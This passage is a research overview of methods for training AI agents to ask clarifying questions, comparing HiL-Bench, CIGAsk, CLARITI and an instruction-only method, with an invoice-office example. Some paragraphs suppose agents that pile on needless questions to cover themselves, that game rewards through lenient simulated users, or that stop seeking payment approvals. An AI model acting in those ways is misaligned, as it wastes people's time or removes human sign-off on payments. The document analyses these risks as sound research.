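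The reward also encourages doubtful questions. In this example, a question that hits a new blocker adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the reward on average if the chance of a hit is more than about 15% (0.1/0.65). The penalty should be higher if the questions go to a head of finance who has little time. With a penalty of 0.55, asking would raise the average reward only if the chance of a hit were better than even.

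After training, both copies asked more relevant questions and found more of the blockers in the test tasks, which accounts for the gains of 28 and 17 points in Ask-F1 that Scale AI reports. Each copy also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. The share of tasks completed rose too, even though the reward didn't depend on completing them. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes that share by more than three points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

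Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, but it may have learned a simpler habit. Every task of both kinds contained three to five blockers, so a model could learn to keep asking until it had found about four hidden facts. That habit would also transfer from databases to software. Ruling it out would require giving the trained model the original, complete tasks and counting its questions, and they don't report such a test. The model received a small penalty for each bad question, but it never trained on a task that needed no questions. Most of the invoice office's 400 monthly invoices need none.

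### Rewarding a question by its answer

CIGAsk, a method Li, Wu and Meng published in September 2026, trains models on clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. In their main test, a model answers questions about tables in financial reports, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", meaning past losses it can set against later tax, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the original question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

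CIGAsk rewards the agent for its final answer and for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A frozen copy of the model estimates that probability with and without the reply in the conversation. The reward for the question is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second, within limits. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. A reply that only repeats the request hardly changes the probability, so the reward is almost zero.

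This can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no reply to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus of 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. It also subtracts 0.3 if the model asks about a clear request. Answering a clear request without a question earns no bonus. Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using a model with seven billion parameters:

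| Rewards in addition to the final answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Reward for the reply only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the reward for the reply makes its questions more useful. Prompting alone did worse. When Li and colleagues told the untrained model that it could ask, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

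Even the trained model asks many unnecessary questions. Out of 1,000 requests, 160 would be ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on 140 of those and on 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. The result depends heavily on the model. With the same training, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones, which would make about one question in six unnecessary. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

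Using a frozen copy to score the questions also seems to matter. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring standard shifted as the model changed. Deng and colleagues let their model score its own questions and still saw a benefit, so this may not always be a problem.

The bonus is the same however serious a mistake would be, so a model trained this way learns to recognise ambiguous requests but not to ask more readily about an irreversible payment than about a heading in a report.

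### Questions that people can answer

Even a question about the information an agent needs is useless if the person doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) took this into account when they trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

They first tested which kinds of missing information do the most harm. When they removed different kinds of information from bug reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other details of what went wrong seemed to matter most, followed by advice on how to fix the bug, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm order. They argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but the paper's text and table give opposite figures for how often error information is missing. If the table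 is right, the kind of information that seemed to matter most is also the kind most often missing.

They then compared questions that had an answer in the full report with questions that didn't. A user can say which version of Python she has or send the error message, but she probably can't say what the best version would be or in what order the program's internal parts run. Similarly, the agent in the invoice office can ask the senior clerk whether the foreman had initialled the delivery note, but not how much weight she gives his initials.

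CLARITI's reward has four equal parts, based on whether the model's questions avoid requesting information already in the report, avoid a standard template, have an answer in the full report, and address the kinds of information that matter most. A language model scores each part separately, and a set of questions that fails one part earns nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward successful repairs directly, because the coding agent would have had to attempt a whole repair for every set of questions.

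They tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports:

| Who asked the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
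| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, repairing only three more faults, but asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the points the agent had lost because of the missing information (14.4 of 19.2). In one case where none of GPT-5's questions had an answer, CLARITI asked nothing.

Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for information that the full report contained and the incomplete one lacked. GPT-5's share was nearly the same. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the third row of the table that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless text. That may partly explain the result, but GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, asked twice as many questions with the same share of answerable ones, and the agent still repaired 29.6% of the faults.

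### Asking without training

A company that rents a model from its developer often can't train it or see inside it. The company could have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers differ, but doing this at every step is slow and expensive. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore relies on instructions alone. At each step, the agent writes down two numbers: its confidence in its next action, and how much the request leaves open, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the second number is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask for clarification.

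Two numbers measure an agent's uncertainty better than one because the agent can be unsure for different reasons. It may have trouble choosing among forty similar shirts that all match the request, which doesn't require a question, or it may not know the customer's size, which it needs to ask about.

Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing a detail. He used the same kind of average as Ask-F1 to score whether each agent asked in the right tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were about 0.28 higher than those of agents that reported only one number. But in the incomplete shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 11%. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household tasks in which GPT-5.1 asked fell from 48% to 4%, so a company would need to choose the threshold for its own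 model. GPT-5.1 was also badly overconfident about its actions in every test.

The extra instructions may distract the agent. Its average success rate was 27.0% with two numbers and 28.6% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It sometimes spent so much effort judging whether the request was complete that it neglected the task.

Nobody has compared this method with CIGAsk or CLARITI on the same tasks. It needs much less computing and labelled data than CIGAsk, whose training took about 22 hours on eight powerful processors and used thousands of labelled examples. However, Matsnev's simulated user reveals the whole original request as soon as the agent asks anything, so his test measures whether an agent asks at the right time, but not the quality of its questions, which CIGAsk's reward for the reply improves. An office could start with the two numbers, record when they led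 to a useful question, and later use that record as training data.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should handle gaps, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version, since replaced, gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A request to do something "as we usually do" can contain such a premise if the office has no usual way of doing it.

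On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how models should interpret people's intent and use judgement in unfamiliar situations, and revises the guidance on side effects.

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in January 2026. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It makes an exception where mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. It also covers "background desiderata", which are standards a response should meet although the user hasn't stated them and might not think to. The haulage company's early payment would be an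 example.

Neither developer gives a number, such as how sure a model must be before it acts, so training has to turn "as appropriate" into behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith suspect that teaching a model a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more broadly. A model that learned always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about helping. A reward for questions could have the same effect, though this is a guess. It could produce an agent that asks the head of finance about every invoice so that no mistake is its fault. CIGAsk's 218 unnecessary questions are a reason to check for this.

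### A user who always knows

In all three training experiments, the trainers knew exactly what was missing because they started with complete information and either removed part of it or used a request that lacked it. HiL-Bench has a list of blockers with their answers, CIGAsk has the right answer and a label for each ambiguous request, and CLARITI has the full report. Each also has a simulated user who can look up the missing fact. No comparable list exists for what the senior clerk knows and uses to make a judgement.

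Simulated users also have to be strict about what they reveal. Deng and colleagues explain that if the user reveals the goal in reply to any question, a model can earn the reward without learning to ask well. Their simulated user answers only specific and relevant questions. CIGAsk's simulated user replies in fewer than 20 words, gives only the one detail that the model asked for, and challenges vague questions.

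HiL-Bench treats broad questions as misses. That works when the agent needs a missing year or account number, but it could discourage the questions that work best for tacit practice. The broad question "What happened with the platers' invoice in March?" got the senior clerk to remember the pallet by the warehouse door, yet it would have earned the agent a 0.1 penalty. An agent trained this way might ask her for a threshold instead, and she might make one up.

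Real people are also less forthcoming than simulated ones, as Tang and colleagues found when people rejected an agent's wrong plans. Li and colleagues tested a more extreme case, using a weak model as the simulated user. It answered correctly in only one of the eight conversations they checked by hand. In another, it was supposed to want administrative expenses but said research and development. The model trained with this simulated user asked for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous requests instead of 87%.

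CIGAsk isn't designed to teach a model to ask such a user fewer questions, though that might seem sensible. Its bonus still adds 0.3 for a question about an ambiguous request, however bad the answer. To learn whom to ask, a model would need to practise with different kinds of users, such as one who remembers the case, one who recites the manual and one who guesses. It would also need records to check their answers against, and a reward based only on the final decision and the time the questions took. Li and colleagues leave noisier answers and answers from humans to later research.

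### Training on decisions instead of explanations

The invoice office can't list what its clerks leave unsaid, but it has a record of their decisions. That may be enough for one part of CIGAsk, the reward for a reply, which requires only a right answer and not a stated rule. Suppose the agent practises on the platers' invoice and first gives "hold" a 10% chance. The clerk tells it that the platers always bill at the end of the month, and the probability rises to 60%. The question then gets a reward of 0.3 × ln 6, or about 0.54, although nobody had written down what she said as a rule.

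Training this way would take more remarks than clerks would give. CIGAsk's settings allow for 300 rounds of training with 32 requests each, or nearly 10,000 practice conversations even if the model attempts each request only once. The agent could instead do most of its practice by looking things up, earning a reward when the supplier's billing history or a delivery note made the recorded decision more likely. It would ask clerks only about the cases that no record explains. The office should train it on older invoices and test it on later ones, preferably including new suppliers, so that it can't succeed by remembering what each supplier got. Someone would also have to remove the split invoices before training, or the agent would earn rewards for predicting them.

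Corrections can supply the label that CIGAsk's bonus needs. If a clerk reverses a payment, the agent should probably have asked about it. If she lets it stand, the agent may have been right not to ask, or she may have missed a mistake. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments in a month, ten of them wrong, and the clerks catch eight. The other two enter the training data as good decisions. Checking another 20 payments at random each month would find one of these missed mistakes only about once every ten months, so it makes more sense to check the kinds of payments nobody would complain about, such as those the clerks should have held.

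A program can easily simulate a person who can't explain her decisions but recognises a wrong one, because it only has to compare the agent's draft with the recorded decision and reply "yes" or "no". The agent has to learn which drafts to show her. Suppose a practice batch contains 40 invoices, and the agent would get 37 right without help. It scores 1 point for each correct decision and loses 0.2 for each invoice it shows. If it shows none, it scores 37. If it shows the six it is least sure about, and all three mistakes are among them, it scores 40 − 1.2 = 38.8. If it shows all 40, it scores only 32. HiL-Bench, CIGAsk and CLARITI don't test this, because their users answer in words. This kind of simulation would work only for decisions with a clear record, which excludes the tone of a payment query.

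Some questions ask for approval rather than information, and all of these rewards would discourage them. If a manager signs 99% of the payments above €5,000, her signature raises the probability that paying is right from 99% to 100%. Under CIGAsk, the agent would gain about 0.003 for asking her and lose 0.3 because the request was clear. An agent trained on this reward would stop asking for signatures. The office therefore has to keep the signature out of the reward and have the bank's software refuse any unsigned payment above €5,000.
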